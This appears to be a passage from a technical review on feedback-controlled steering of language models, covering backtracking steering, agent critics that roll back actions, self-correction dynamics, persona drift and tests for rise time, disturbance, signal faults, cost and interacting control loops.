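Regenerating a long answer because of its last sentence discards the good text before it. FASB, the backtracking system mentioned at the start, deletes only recent tokens and steers the replacement. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) built it to improve truthfulness and described it in *Steering When Necessary*. They trained a probe on each of a model's attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens) and kept the 24 most accurate probes. After every token, the program averages the probes' estimates of how likely it is that the answer has gone wrong. If this average $p$ exceeds a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, the program deletes the last ten tokens and generates again from there, adding the probes' weights as steering vectors with strength $\alpha p$.

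They tested each part of the method with Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, which again combines truthfulness and informativeness in one score.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Same strength for every answer | 76.1 |
| Decision from the question alone | 72.6 |
| Alarm during the answer, without going back | 62.1 |
| FASB | 80.6 |
| FASB with a fixed strength after the alarm | 82.1 |

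Without backtracking, steering when the alarm went off made answers worse than not steering at all. By the time the probes detect a false claim, the model has already written part of it, and steering the rest of the sentence can't remove it. Going back ten tokens added 18.5 points. On written answers, making the steering strength proportional to the alarm lowered the score by 1.5 points compared with a fixed strength, although it helped on multiple-choice questions. So the gain in written answers comes from deciding when to steer and where to restart, and a simple on-off rule was enough for the strength.

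Steering also made the model more evasive. Truthful answers rose from 67% to 94%, while informative ones fell from nearly 100% to 86%. The method also reaches back only ten tokens. That may be a large part of a short TruthfulQA answer, but in a long argument the mistake that matters could be hundreds of tokens back.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

For agents, going back means undoing an action. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor that is good at predicting failure is also good at preventing it. Their monitor, called a critic, is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads an agent's work so far and estimates the chance that the task will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from two of their three benchmarks. On held-out tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.94, but this figure is less certain than its 1,372 samples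 suggest because they come from only 21 tasks.

When the estimate exceeded 60% in the rollback condition, the program undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the warning condition, it instead let the action stand and added a message that the critic predicted failure and the agent should reconsider. An agent had 15 actions per task, and the program could step in up to three times.

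The benchmarks were HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks in a simulator). The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
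| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, the critic never helped. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotPotQA with rollback and more than 30 on GAIA. Vasudev and colleagues also tried rescaling the critic's estimates to improve their calibration, but this didn't change the overall result.

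The damage on HotPotQA came almost entirely from alarms in the first two steps, on questions the agent had already answered correctly. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately and correctly answered "Gweilo". After three alarms it returned Chinese characters instead, which counted as wrong. In other runs, an alarm set off a search, the search set off another alarm, and the agent used up its steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of questions with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

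Better timing recovered only part of the loss. Qwen solved 49% of HotPotQA questions when rollbacks came at random moments but as often as the critic triggered them. It solved 51% with the critic's timing and 54% with the best threshold, still below the 57% it solved without rollbacks. Allowing rollbacks only after the fifth step gave 53%. On ALFWorld, a similar rule removed the benefit of rollbacks because the useful corrections came early. More informative warnings, which the agent model wrote itself, helped Qwen a little but lowered MiniMax's score from 36.7% to 24.7%.

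### When stepping in pays

The results follow from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic. Of those failures, the intervention turns a share $r$ into successes (recovery). Of the tasks the agent would have solved, it turns a share $d$ into failures (disruption). The success rate then changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $p\,r + p\,d > d$, so intervention helps only if

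$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

An intervention that breaks successes at a higher rate than it repairs failures can improve the overall success rate only if the agent fails more than half the time without it. With rollback, MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to 38%, so rollback disrupted at least 41% of the tasks the agent would have solved, and more if it recovered any of the others.

Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the critic. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The threshold is

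$$\frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} = 82\%$$

The agent was failing 89% of the tasks, so intervening should help under the rule. The expected gain is $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56$, or about 4.5 percentage points.

The pilot can't confirm the rule, because the formula only restates the difference between the two success rates. The full set of 202 tasks is a better test, and its results matched the predicted direction but not the size. The agent failed 94% of those tasks, so the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained 2.1 points and the warning 2.8. The warning's gain has a one-sided p-value of 0.014, or 0.056 after correction for the four variants tested.

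Estimates from a pilot this small are imprecise. An agent that solves 11% of tasks will solve only five or six of 50, and $d$ is estimated from those successes. If the true recovery rate were 7% instead of 12%, the threshold would be 89% and the gain would disappear. The test is much better at detecting large harm, such as MiniMax's, than at confirming a small benefit.

Both rates also include luck, since two runs of an agent don't solve the same tasks. Qwen solved 57% of HotPotQA questions per run, but 68% in at least one of two runs. A second run with no intervention would therefore count as recovering about 26% of the first run's failures and disrupting about 19% of its successes. The luck cancels in the net change, but not in $r$ or $d$. Running the agent twice without the critic would show how much of each rate is due to the critic.

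Even a perfect critic, one that intervened only on runs that were going to fail, would gain little here. Its $d$ would be zero and its gain would be $p\,r$, so rollback on HotPotQA could add 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Finishing two runs and always picking the better one would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between complete runs when $d$ exceeds $r$. That is sensible because it leaves good runs alone, but it needs a selector that works, and the critic picked the right run on two of the eight questions where Qwen's runs disagreed.

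### Detecting an error without predicting failure

Part of the trouble may be that an alarm can be correct without indicating whether the answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe on the model's activations learned to distinguish corrupted problems from clean ones.

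The probe did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups, which used Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It also worked on types of error that were missing from its training data. But when the same probe had to predict which corruptions would make the model fail a problem it otherwise solved, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. This second result is less precise than the first because the models solved only 13 to 31% of the clean problems, which left few correct answers that corruption could change.

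Goel and colleagues then used the probe as an alarm with three different responses. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted problems.

| Response to an alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

Regenerating the step had a larger net gain than sampling continuations, five answers against three, but it broke almost as many answers as it rescued. Sampling continuations broke fewer answers. On Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four and broke none, though a split at least that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. It also took about ten times as much computation. According to the abstract, the recheck request breaks about as many answers as it rescues, which doesn't match the zeros in the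 paper's table.

The best response depended on the type of error. Regenerating rescued seven problems and broke one when the corrupted step had the wrong unit, but it rescued two and broke four when the step confused a percentage with its complement. There were only 9 to 16 problems of each type, so this is weak evidence that a program should match its response to the error.

Regenerating a step also reduced the share of corrupted problems that set off the probe's alarm from nearly all to about a third, but correct answers did not rise to match. Judged by its alarm rate alone, the loop would have looked successful. For retries, the pilot therefore has to score final answers and count separately the wrong answers that retries correct and the correct answers that they make wrong.

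### Answers that flip back and forth

Self-correction repeats the cycle without an outside monitor. The model reviews its answer, revises it and reviews the revision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe it with two probabilities, which match the recovery and disruption rates above. If each round corrects a share $r$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of right ones, accuracy $A$ follows

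$$A_{t+1} = (1-d-r)\,A_t + r$$

This has the same form as the proportional loop worked out by hand. Accuracy settles at $r/(r+d)$ wherever it starts, which is 67% for $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$. A model that starts at 50% improves to 55% and then 58.5%, while one that starts at 80% declines to 76% and then 73%. The settling point is also the break-even point of the previous rule, since 67% accuracy means a failure rate of 33%, or $d/(r+d)$. Further rounds help only a model whose accuracy is below that level.

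Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy in the next several. The predictions closely followed measured accuracy over five rounds, across eight models and eight datasets. Average accuracy would alternately rise and fall only if $r + d$ were above 1, which they didn't find.

But individual answers can keep changing after average accuracy levels off. At the settling point in the example, each round turns 6.7% of all answers from right to wrong and another 6.7% from wrong to right, so 13% of answers change while accuracy stays at 67%. A designer who logs only accuracy would conclude that the loop had settled.

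*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) measured how often a model oscillates when retrying, which it defined as leaving an answer and returning to it two rounds later. With GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, this happened on 14.5% of tasks when the prompt just asked the model to reconsider, and on 11.2% with Self-Refine, in which the model first writes a critique. The paper's own system looks for the type and location of the error, stops when its error score levels off, and returns to the previous version if the score gets worse. It oscillated on 3.6% of tasks.

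The system also solved 79.8% of tasks, against 70.3% for Self-Refine and 58.4% without correction. Some of this advantage comes from extra computation, since each check generates five new solutions. Removing the stopping rule raised oscillation to 10.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. A loop that stops sooner has fewer chances to oscillate, so the lower oscillation rate doesn't show that the remaining corrections were better. Wu and colleagues also report fewer harmful corrections, but they define harm by the same error score that triggers the return to an earlier version.

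Models change their answers more often in free text than in multiple choice. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in both formats, with up to five rounds of revision. In free text, early rounds corrected many mistakes, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. In multiple choice, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept the right ones but seldom fixed a wrong first choice. Weak models may gain nothing even in the first round. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), one revision by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

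Retrying until the text stops changing can still leave errors in it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a critique based on the same misconception as the draft may only rephrase the error. The text may also never stop changing. According to the model in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), revisions shrink each round until they reach a minimum size set by random sampling, so a rule that waits for smaller changes than that would run until the retry limit.

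The more reliable remedy is to reduce $d$ by leaving correct answers unchanged. If $d$ is zero and $r$ is not, the formula predicts that accuracy rises toward 100%, and Yang and colleagues observed this when a perfect checker decided which answers to revise. Real checkers are imperfect. In code generation, the checker is often a set of automatically written tests, and a faulty test can reject a correct program and trigger a needless revision. *ExeCRE* (2026) therefore discards tests derived from reference programs that it rates below 0.95 for reliability. Its accuracy did not dip in the early rounds on either model tested.

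## Testing the whole loop

A loop with a sound probe and a stable gain may still do no better than a constant push. The finished loop therefore needs its own tests, scored by a measure the controller doesn't use.

### Comparisons that isolate feedback

The first tests compare the loop with simpler ways of applying the same amount of steering to the same prompts.

| Condition | What the program applies | What it means if the loop does better |
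|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Nothing | The loop has an effect |
| Fixed correction | The loop's average strength at every token | Varying the strength helps |
| Shuffled corrections | The loop's own logged corrections in random order | Their timing helps |
| Borrowed corrections | The log from a different prompt, token by token | Responding to this particular run helps |

Shuffling also changes how much steering falls on the first tokens, and Zhu and Zhu found that this early steering often produces most of the effect. A loop that steers hard at the start could therefore beat its shuffled version without responding to anything. A borrowed log avoids this problem because it keeps the early steering in place.

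Pushes with the same average strength can also do different amounts of damage. A constant strength of 1 and an alternation between 0 and 2 have the same average, but the mean square is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Since the damage from small pushes grows with the square of their strength, testers should report both the average and the mean square. They should also compare the loop with the best constant strength from a sweep, since the loop's average may be a poor constant.

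Few studies come close to this standard. For token-level controllers, the best-matched tests come from Eshraghi and colleagues, who included random timing, and Hashmi and colleagues, who included a separate constant for each question.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested when to remind a model of its persona during a conversation. Four language models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a 54-point scale. The program reminded the model either on a fixed schedule or whenever the rating had moved by about 4.3 points from its first value. The table shows how much each method slowed the loss of the persona compared with no reminders.

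| Content of the reminder | Fixed schedule | Triggered by drift |
|---|---|---|
| The full persona description | 35% | 38% |
| A general two-sentence reminder | 22% | 27% |
| An instruction about the specific behaviors that had drifted | Not tested | 87% |

Triggered reminders had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, although the triggered version typically used four or five reminders and the fixed schedule used three. Using the measurement to decide what to correct appeared to help much more. But the same ratings triggered the reminders, determined which behaviors the monitor mentioned and supplied the final score. To test the 87% result properly, an experimenter would send each student the instructions written for a different student and have separate raters judge the conversations.

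### A sudden change of setpoint

In a step test, the program changes the setpoint partway through a run, and the tester records three numbers. Rise time is how long the behavior takes to cover 90% of the change. Overshoot is how far it goes past the new setpoint, as a share of the change. Settling time is how long it takes to reach its final value and stay there, to within 5% of the change.

The two integral controllers in the hand-worked loop show why one number is not enough.

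| Integral gain | Rise time | Overshoot | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 tokens | 1% | 10 tokens |
| 0.5 | 3 tokens | 61% | 37 tokens |

The second controller looks better if the test stops after three tokens. In a real model, sampling noise can hide the pattern in a single run, so the tester should average many runs and look at the spread between them.

The test needs steps in both directions, because a behavior may be easier to start than to stop. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes steering single neurons and then removing the steering. One behavior mostly reverted, but a switch to another language persisted because the text already written kept it going. Without any steering, the model also continued in that language on 11 of 12 prompts when the answer already began in it, compared with none of 12 after an ordinary opening. For such a behavior, cutting the steering to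 zero won't lower the signal, so the controller has to steer the other way or replace some of the text.

### Following a moving target

A controller that handles a single step change in its target may still lag behind a target that keeps moving. If the setpoint in the hand-worked loop rises by $r$ per token, the output eventually trails it by $0.4r/K_i$, where $K_i$ is the integral gain. With $K_i = 0.1$ and a rise of 0.02 per token, the gap is 0.08. Doubling the speed doubles the gap, so a tracking test should use several speeds.

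Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a storm. An artist rated the novella's 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and the ratings, divided by 12, became the target. Llama 3.2 3B then wrote an endless sea story in passages of up to 150 tokens, continuing each time from its own recent output. The researchers compressed or stretched the same sequence of ratings to five lengths, from 32 passages to 8,464.

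For each passage, the adaptive method generates eight continuations with different steering settings. A probe scores each continuation for storminess, and the program keeps the one whose score is closest to the target. Static steering generates one continuation, using the setting that came closest to the target in earlier tests. The prompting method describes the desired wind force in words.

| Method | Correlation with target | Average error | Passages judged degenerate |
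|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.36 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 0.12 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 0.046 | 58% |

The tracking figures cover all five speeds, and the last column covers the runs with one passage per paragraph. A judge model rated 50% of the passages generated without steering as degenerate, meaning they were incoherent, left the story or sounded like a chatbot.

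The target's speed had little effect on adaptive steering, whose correlation varied by only about 0.01 between runs. The program can jump from its calmest candidate to its stormiest in one passage, and it has no accumulated error to unwind.

The probe that chose the passages also scored them, so Wei and colleagues had the artist rate 156 generated passages in shuffled order. His ratings correlated with the target at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting. These results support the comparison with prompting, but the paper doesn't report this correlation for static steering.

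Adaptive steering also had eight attempts per passage, while static steering had one. Suppose static steering's errors were spread evenly between 0 and 0.24, which would give the reported average of 0.12. The smallest of eight independent errors would then average about 0.03. Sampling eight continuations at one setting and keeping the one closest to the target might therefore work just as well, unless all eight shared the same error. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so it can't separate the benefit of varying the steering setting from the benefit of choosing among eight texts.

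When Wei and colleagues added a second probe to reject degenerate candidates, the share of degenerate passages fell by a factor of two to three, but the correlation with the target dropped from 0.96 to 0.79. Tracking failed mainly in calm scenes. At wind forces of 2 or less, the average error was 0.19 to 0.32, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 before. The storm probe had been scoring off-story text as calm, so some of the earlier accuracy had come from degenerate passages. Once the program rejected such text, few calm candidates remained.

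### Disturbing the run

The advantage of feedback should be clearest when something unexpected pushes the behavior away from the setpoint. The tester can change the topic or insert a contrary instruction, then record the largest deviation, the recovery time and any lasting offset. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked models for exactly three bullet points in an academic tone and then, over several turns, requested a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. Testers can use this as a template, with a short program that counts the bullet points without relying on the controller's signal.

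A control conversation of the same length shows whether the disturbance caused the offset. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), users repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and the model was then told to answer factually. A gap of 0.303 remained on the paper's measure of lasting influence, compared with −0.007 after a neutral conversation of equal length.

Recovery can also take longer when new input arrives while the model is generating output. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports that speech models stay in their speaking state much longer when a user interrupts them than when no one does. A gain chosen from a delay measured without interruptions may therefore be too high to be safe when users interrupt.

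Wei and colleagues tested recovery by starting from ten earlier passages, some or all of them degenerate. Without intervention, 82% of continuations were clean after ten clean passages and 28% after ten degenerate ones. On contexts with at least two degenerate passages, detecting bad continuations and sampling again raised the clean share by 14.6 percentage points. Steering the new attempts as well added nothing, with a gain of 13.7 points. Constant steering raised the share by 1.8 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

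### Corrupting and removing the signal

Next, the tester deliberately corrupts the signal. Adding a constant 0.3 to the reading should lower the true behavior by about 0.3 if the controller has a full integral. If nothing changes, the controller may be stuck at its strength limit or not using the signal. Adding noise shows how much random variation the gain passes on to the text. Adding delay shows how close the loop is to instability. In the hand-worked loop with proportional gain 1.2, the swings die out when the reading is two tokens late and grow when it is three tokens late.

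Real observers can have large biases on ordinary text. Wei and colleagues found that a degeneracy probe whose only training examples of good text were the model's own clean outputs classified 70% of the paragraphs in a Conrad novella as degenerate. They fixed this by adding the novella to the training examples. Running known good text through the observer is an easy way to find such errors.

The tester should then remove the signal altogether. If the software replaces a missing reading with zero, the controller calculates a large error. In the hand-worked loop with the weaker integral, the command would jump from 0.4 to 0.8 and reach 1.8 ten tokens later, although the text needed no extra correction. A frozen reading is harder to notice, especially at the setpoint, where the error is zero. The software should treat missing, unchanging and impossible values as faults. When it detects one,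 it should stop updating the integral and either switch to a fixed correction tested in advance or end the answer. The software passes only if it does this before the behavior leaves its acceptable range.

### Long runs and drift

A loop tuned on 200-token answers may fail after 20,000 tokens. Testing should include a run well past the tuning length and an uncorrected run of the same length for comparison, because models also drift without steering.

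Studies disagree about whether drift levels off. In the persona experiment by Leins and colleagues, the average score without reminders fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at turn 28. Reminders slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between checkpoints when there was no reminder and hardly changed when there was one. Part of this difference comes from the early decline, before any reminders. Still, a tester who measures only right after each correction may miss much of the drift.

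Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1 and fitted

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$. They interpret a negative $b$ as a force pulling the model back. But if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, $b$ would be −1, since a high value is usually followed by a lower one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimates were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44, which means that each deviation is −1.44 times the previous one. In the paper's own linear model, those swings grow. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, too few to settle the question either way. The divergence did stay within a limited range during the experiment, which is better evidence for the paper's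 conclusion than the fitted slopes.

In much longer sessions, some drift seems to appear early and then stop growing. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding sessions, one of them 9,643 agent steps long. At chosen points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question did not affect the original session. They compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. However, its size depended on which judge scored the answers, and the average of two judges showed no clear drift. In a September 2026 extension of the study, Opus 5 drifted strongly and GPT-6 hardly at all.

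Lu and colleagues found that activations drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in coding. A long coding test is therefore weak evidence of how the loop will perform in a long therapy conversation.

Constant steering doesn't remove the problem. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), the effect of a fixed role vector declined over 30 turns at a rate indistinguishable from the decline under prompting. Combining the prompt with the vector gave the strongest initial effect but a faster decline, and both ended at the same level.

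### Worst cases

Averages can hide rare failures that matter more than the typical result. If a loop runs away in 1 of 400 answers, a test of 100 answers has a 78% chance of containing no such failure. If no failures occur in $n$ independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

Targeted methods can estimate rare failures with fewer runs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models write extremely long answers by raising the length threshold in stages. With thresholds of 32,768 to 100,000 tokens, the estimates ranged from 0.2% to 11.5%, and each took at most 2,800 runs. Answers that failed to stop tended to continue to whatever limit was set, so a loop needs a hard limit on length as well as a good average score.

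For every test, testers should report the worst few percent of runs, including the largest overshoot and the longest recovery. They should also read those outputs, since a single score may not show what went wrong. The 50-task pilot described for retries is too small to reveal rare failures.

### Running costs

The controller's arithmetic usually takes negligible compute. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that their per-token decision takes about a millionth of the compute of a forward pass. Producing the signal and the extra text can take far more.

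In the Typhoon installation, generating the eight candidates took 0.145 seconds of computing per second of speech, and scoring them with the probe took 0.004. With speech synthesis, the total was 0.49, fast enough for live use. Leins and colleagues used judge models instead of a probe as the observer, and each conversation needed 28 ratings for 14 replies from the simulated student.

The steering method also affects generation time. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) timed four diffusion language models. Adding a vector changed generation time by at most 3%, while steering through a sparse autoencoder increased it by 5 to 51%.

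The test report should include the typical and slowest time per token, the delay before the first token, and memory use. If the loop needs several candidates or judge calls, the fixed correction should get the same amount of compute, for example by generating eight answers at fixed strength and choosing the best.

### Loops that affect each other

A deployed system may have one loop for tone, another for safety and a monitor watching both. Loops that are stable alone can become unstable together. With a proportional gain of 3, the hand-worked loop multiplies each deviation by −0.7, so the swings die out. Now suppose two such loops control different behaviors, and steering either behavior also moves the other half as far. A deviation that both share is multiplied by

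$$0.8 - 0.5 \times 3 \times 1.5 = -1.45$$

and grows at every token. To find such links, the tester changes one setpoint at a time and records every signal, then repeats the test with the other loops switched off.

Steering can also set off a monitor without changing the text. *Steering Awareness* (2025) derives how easily a linear detector can pick up a push of strength $\alpha$ along direction $v$:

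$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes the normal variation in activations, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the push doubles the ratio. If the program steers harder when a monitor raises an alarm, the push can cause more alarms and still more steering.

A monitor placed a few layers after the steering may still react to the added vector rather than to a problem in the text. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), subtracting the vector at a later layer removed the steering effect in all 14 cases, up to about layer 18 to 25. The effect therefore still depended on the vector through the middle of the network, where a probe could detect it. The tester can check for this by running the finished text through the model without steering. If the monitor's score returns to normal, the vector caused the alarm,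 and if it stays high, the problem is in the text.

McKenzie and colleagues observed steered models correcting themselves, which is another feedback loop to test for. Disturbing the model with the controller off shows how much of the recovery comes from the model itself.

### From symptom to cause

Several faults look alike in the output, and their remedies can conflict. For example, Eshraghi and colleagues found that steering every token raised the share of repeated three-word sequences from 1% to 9%, so weaker steering may reduce repetition. But a model can also repeat itself because its context already contains repetitive text, which weaker steering doesn't remove.

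| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alternate between too much and too little | The gain is too high for the delay | Halve the gain. If the swings shrink, the controller was causing them; if they don't, test with the controller off. |
| The score is good but the behavior is bad | The push moves the reading directly, or the loop selects text that the score overrates | Score the same text without steering. If the score drops, the push raised it; if it stays high, compare it with human ratings. |
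| The behavior stays short of the setpoint by a constant amount | Missing or leaky integral, strength limit, or biased probe | Read the log. An error of zero points to probe bias, and a command above the limit points to saturation. A steady error with the command below the limit points to the integral. |
| The loop overcorrects long after the problem has passed | Windup or a late signal | Compare the requested strength with the applied strength. A long period above the limit points to windup; otherwise, measure the signal's delay. |
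| Repetition rises during the run | Steering is too strong, or the context is already repetitive | Continue from the same text with steering off. If the repetition persists, remove the repetitive text; if it stops, lower the maximum strength. |
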